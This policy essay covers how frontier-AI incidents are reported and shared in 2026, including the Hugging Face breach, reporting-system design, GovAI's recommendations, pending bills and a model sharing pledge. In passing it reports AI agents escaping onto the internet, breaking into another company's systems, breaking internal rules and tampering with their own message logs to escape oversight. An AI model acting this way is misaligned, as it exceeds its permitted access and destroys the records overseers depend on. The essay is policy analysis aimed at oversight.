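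Companies that disclosed incidents drew official scrutiny. After OpenAI's announcement, 15 states told it to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. The EU reportedly sent its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had briefed the Commission in July. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A developer deciding whether to disclose its next incident will have noticed this. But authorities can hardly ignore an intrusion because the company responsible was honest about it, and the companies might have fared much worse if someone else had exposed them.

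Developers also have a reasonable argument for taking time, because early reports can be wrong. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that three models had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI later reported that there were two. On July 19, OpenAI's investigators saw no sign that the alert they were handling was related to Hugging Face. A notice sent that day would have described an internal problem and left out the link to Hugging Face, which was the most important fact.

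The Hugging Face case is also the best evidence against waiting to report. Hugging Face published its statement three days after the attack ended, when it did not know who the attacker was. The statement led OpenAI to get in touch and gave its investigators something to compare with their own findings. Had Hugging Face waited until it had identified the attacker, both companies would probably have taken longer to work out what had happened. An institution can safely report early if it clearly marks what it does not yet know and can correct the report later without being penalized for the first version.

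### Incidents that nobody has reported

Only the table's column for the public has an entry in every row, because the table can include only incidents that became public. Newsom's November announcement referred to "dozens of recent incidents", many more than the seven listed here, and nobody knows how many others developers have kept to themselves or failed to notice.

In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had no incidents. Google and Meta have since disclosed incidents. It would therefore be a mistake to rank developers by how many incidents they have disclosed. OpenAI has the most rows in the table, but it may have run more tests, looked harder for incidents afterwards or attracted more attention from journalists.

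Reports under California's SB 53 are confidential and the state has not yet published its first summary, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators, but does not list mandatory reporting as a source.

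Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two lists. Suppose that developers disclose 10 incidents and outsiders separately discover 8, of which 4 are also on the developers' list. The developers disclosed half of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also disclosed half of all incidents, the total is about 20, including 6 on neither list. The method works only if the lists are independent and every incident has some chance of appearing on each. Neither condition holds for the AI incidents of 2026. The lists are not independent, because Hugging Face's statement helped OpenAI identify its own part in the attack, and some of the other disclosures probably followed from OpenAI's. And an agent that broke the rules inside its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in May, might leave no trace that outsiders could find.

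## Proposals for AI reporting and sharing, held against the evidence

Researchers, legislators and developers have proposed ways to get AI incidents reported, and most of their ideas come from industries with decades of practice in incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines American reporting systems in nine fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and health care. It sets out seven choices a system's designer has to make.

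| Choice | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn from failures, or hold someone responsible | Few systems do both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders, to a company, a regulator or another body | Regulators usually run the compulsory systems |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not cover both safety and rights |
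| Stage of harm | Hazard, dangerous situation, near miss or actual harm | Near misses far outnumber harmful events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or required by law | Legal duties usually cover only severe harm |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies' compulsory reports are usually open or confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Reports teach little unless someone investigates them |

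The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. Systems meant for learning tend to send reports to a body without enforcement powers, as in aviation. A regulator deters reports from people who fear punishment, and it may prefer not to hear about incidents that make its own supervision look poor. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and enforcement may need two systems.

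Having a body other than the regulator collect reports does not guarantee that anyone will submit them. The US railway regulator copied the aviation reporting system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Railway companies vary greatly in size, so the count does not show what share of workers could report. A pilot can report to NASA without an airline's consent, whereas the railway scheme depended on companies joining. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would also depend on companies choosing to join.

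In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. A reporting duty that applies only after serious harm, as California's mostly does, leaves out nearly all of these incidents and near misses.

Vague thresholds also let companies avoid reporting. When American carmakers had to hand over documents on safety defects, some denied that the defects concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the same defect. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also stolen the key. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Kesari also found that a duty to report breaches to state attorneys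 general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1%. These are among the few figures that link a reporting duty to less harm rather than just more reports.

Wei and Heim chose industries for their well-developed reporting systems, so the comparison can't show how much worse an industry does without one. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they left out security incidents in which outsiders attack an AI system. They also doubt that aviation's voluntary system would work for AI, because developers compete fiercely, have almost no unions to help run a scheme, and sell products that can cause harm in many fields.

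### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its recommendations in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. They address five problems, and earlier cases offer some evidence on each.

| Problem | Recommendation | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Require reports of near misses, and include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet six weeks before the attack |
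| Attribution and records | Make it easier to tell whose agent did something, and specify which data developers must keep | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| Candour | Try out a safe harbour for early, frank reports | Pilots reported to NASA after holding back from the FAA |
| Investigation | Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI limited its outside investigators to 18 days of events |
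| Spread of lessons | Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | A warning before the 1974 TWA crash reached only one airline's pilots |

The case for wider coverage is strong, because most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests and fell outside California's definition. Attribution is harder, because a label that identifies an agent's owner helps only if the agent carries it, and some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own message logs. Records stored where agents can't reach them would be more dependable. Wei and Heim describe how companies that fear lawsuits write less down, and a rule on which records companies must keep would also counter that.

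The evidence for a safe harbour is mixed. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But people often share less than they promise, and a broad safe harbour can block enforcement, as the FAA complained in the 1970s. For these reasons, GovAI's proposal to run a trial is sensible.

Independent investigators would cost money and need access to confidential systems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has no power to regulate. It lets the companies involved take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim note that companies cooperate partly to learn what the investigators find. An AI investigator could offer the same incentive.

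### The Frontier Model Forum's objections

The Frontier Model Forum had warned against several of these ideas four months before GovAI's brief. It argued that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports, in addition to its arguments about buried reports and discouraged sharing.

Whether a broad duty would bury serious reports depends on how many near misses there are and how many people read the reports. Suppose that developers cause 10 harmful incidents a year, and that near misses are 300 times as common, as in the highest hospital estimate. If an analyst needs four hours for each report, 3,000 near misses take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time analysts, which a government could easily afford. But AI agents can attempt thousands of tasks at once. If the duty covered every blocked attempt to break a rule, and there were 30,000 of those for each harmful incident, the same work would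 need about 700 analysts. The Forum's warning is therefore a good reason to define near misses narrowly, for instance as cases in which an agent got past a control, but only weakly supports excluding them. The Forum itself asks for precise definitions, and the carmakers' behaviour supports that request.

The Forum is probably right that companies will share less if what they tell a rival can become evidence against them. A legislator could address this by requiring developers to report an event to the state whether or not they have told anyone else. A developer might still fear that a rival's copy of its warning would reveal that it had failed to file a report. A ban on using shared warnings as evidence would reduce that fear, and the state could still act on what it found by other means. The FAA works under a similar ban.

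The Forum's main objection to deadlines is that some rules assume a developer has already found the cause and measured the damage. Requiring a short first notice and then a full report avoids this problem. Wei and Heim suggest this two-stage duty for severe AI incidents, because the first notice lets officials decide whether to act while the developer keeps investigating. Hugging Face's early statement, which named no attacker, was much like such a first notice.

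### Bills before Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Under the bill, developers would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of learning of an incident and add new information as they found it, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. A developer that failed to report could pay up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation. The Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Developers know most about which events matter, but consulting them would also give them a say in how much they must report.

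The FRONTIER Act, another House proposal, uses a definition close to California's. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning injury. If the full text does the same, the Hugging Face breach might have qualified. Anthropic has drafted a third bill, which would also send reports of major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

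The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state rules on incident reporting. A single national rule could help avoid the problem in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, which makes the data hard to combine. But a weak federal threshold would replace any stronger state one. Under all three proposals, the department that receives reports would also help enforce the rules, much as the FAA did when pilots would not confide in it. That may be acceptable for serious incidents, which the law can require companies to report, but it makes frank accounts of near misses less likely.

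### A sharing centre for AI

Reports to a government do not automatically reach other developers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked better sharing of incidents and security information second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the measures they considered. Such rankings reflect experts' expectations rather than evidence of what has worked.

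The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, like those in other industries. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. In February 2026, an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said that talks were continuing and that he did not know when they would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not seem to have opened by late 2026. (A private body in Florida launched under the same name in October 2025.)

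How large a role CISA would play is also uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the agency was missing from public discussions of the President's new AI task force. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the task force met on November 12 and discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. It announced no rule.

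IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own information-sharing centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres, which already have members and staff, could do this job. But their members mostly exchange news of attacks against them, whereas a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system has to admit a fault. Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse, does not solve this problem either. It handles software flaws that AI helps to find, and companies still have questions about liability and confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

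Companies want legal protection before they join such bodies, and the government has not always provided it. ANCHOR-CI, Homeland Security's new council on threats to critical infrastructure, lacks the liability protections its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

Antitrust protection is more contested. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defence bill. It would let rivals exchange information about serious AI risks, but not prices or costs, if they did so in good faith and used the information only for security. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had met the conditions, which might make cautious lawyers uneasy. Nine co-sponsors from both parties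 backed a separate House bill on the subject in July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators sought an exemption too. None of these texts appears to have become law by late 2026.

Antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a milder remedy: the antitrust agencies could issue guidance for AI similar to their 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical data on cyberattacks was unlikely to cause concern. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, but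 it could cover incident reports without covering agreements to delay new models. Latta's amendment would allow both, although an agreement to delay is much closer to what cartels do.

Legal cover would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. The Forum's six members already exchange some information under existing law, and few companies sent indicators in the early years of the 2015 cyber act, despite its antitrust protection. Legal cover makes sending a report safer but gives no one a reason to do it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a bond as an incentive. Developers would pay it before joining a scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. The scheme would already hold the money, which avoids the problem with clinical trials, where the government could fine sponsors but did not. But someone would have to judge good faith, and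 a developer could still refuse to join.

### Rewriting one vague promise

Suppose that a developer promises that it "will share relevant safety information in a timely manner". The developer decides what is relevant, who should receive it and what counts as timely, so almost nothing it does could break the promise. A version that someone could check might read:

1. Trigger: The developer will send a notice whenever one of its AI models gets into a computer system or network without permission, or evades monitoring. This applies in training, testing and internal use, whether or not the model causes harm.
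2. Content: The first notice will state what the model did and when, which outside systems it reached, and what the developer does not yet know. A full report will explain the cause and the repairs. The developer may leave out users' data and working methods of attack, but must say that it has done so.
3. Deadline: The first notice is due within 72 hours of the first staff report or automated alert, and the full report within 30 days.
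4. Recipient: The developer will send the notice to the duty officer at a sharing centre, who will warn other developers, and to the security contact of any organisation whose systems the model entered.
5. Permitted use: Recipients may use the notice only to prevent, investigate or repair incidents.
6. Protection: The centre will remove the developer's name before warning others. Regulators may not use the notice as evidence against the developer, except in cases of crime or deliberate concealment.
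7. Test: Twice a year, the developer will send an unannounced test notice. The duty officer must confirm within 24 hours that someone able to act has read it.
8. Outside check: Every year, an independent evaluator will compare the developer's logs with its notices and publish how many were due and how many it sent on time.

| Addition | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff treat a near miss as an internal matter | More reports of minor events, and analysts to read them |
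| Content | The recipient can't tell what to do, a common complaint about cyber indicators | Time from staff who are also containing the incident |
| Deadline | The developer waits to finish its own investigation, as OpenAI did in the Australian case | Some first notices will be wrong |
| Recipient | The warning lands in a general inbox | A duty officer available at all hours |
| Permitted use | A rival exploits the warning commercially | Some useful research becomes off limits, and someone must police the rule |
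| Protection | Lawyers hold the notice back for fear of penalties | Regulators may find some violations harder to prove |
| Test | Nobody notices a dead address until a real emergency | A few hours of work a year |
| Outside check | Outsiders can't tell whether silence means that nothing happened | Evaluators' pay, and the risk that they leak confidential material |

The Forum's agreement already has a version of the fifth clause. It limits recipients to nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards and preparing for incidents.

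Under the new wording, OpenAI would have had to send a notice by May 29, 2026, three days after its staff saw agents on the internet and 43 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Other developers could then have checked their own tests, but they might have ignored the warning, since OpenAI's own staff did not see how serious the behaviour was.

A developer's pledge does not bind a regulator, so the part of the sixth clause that applies to regulators needs a law. Removing the developer's name is also weak protection when so few companies train such models that a rival can often guess which one is involved.

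The outside evaluator can check a sample of events instead of all of them. Suppose 300 events in a year's logs met the trigger and the developer failed to report 30. An evaluator who examined 30 of the 300 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one unreported event. If the developer had failed to report only three, the chance would drop to about 27%, so the evaluator should also look separately at the most serious events. Neither method can find events that are missing from the logs, so the clause would work only alongside GovAI's rule on records, with the logs kept where the agents can't alter them.
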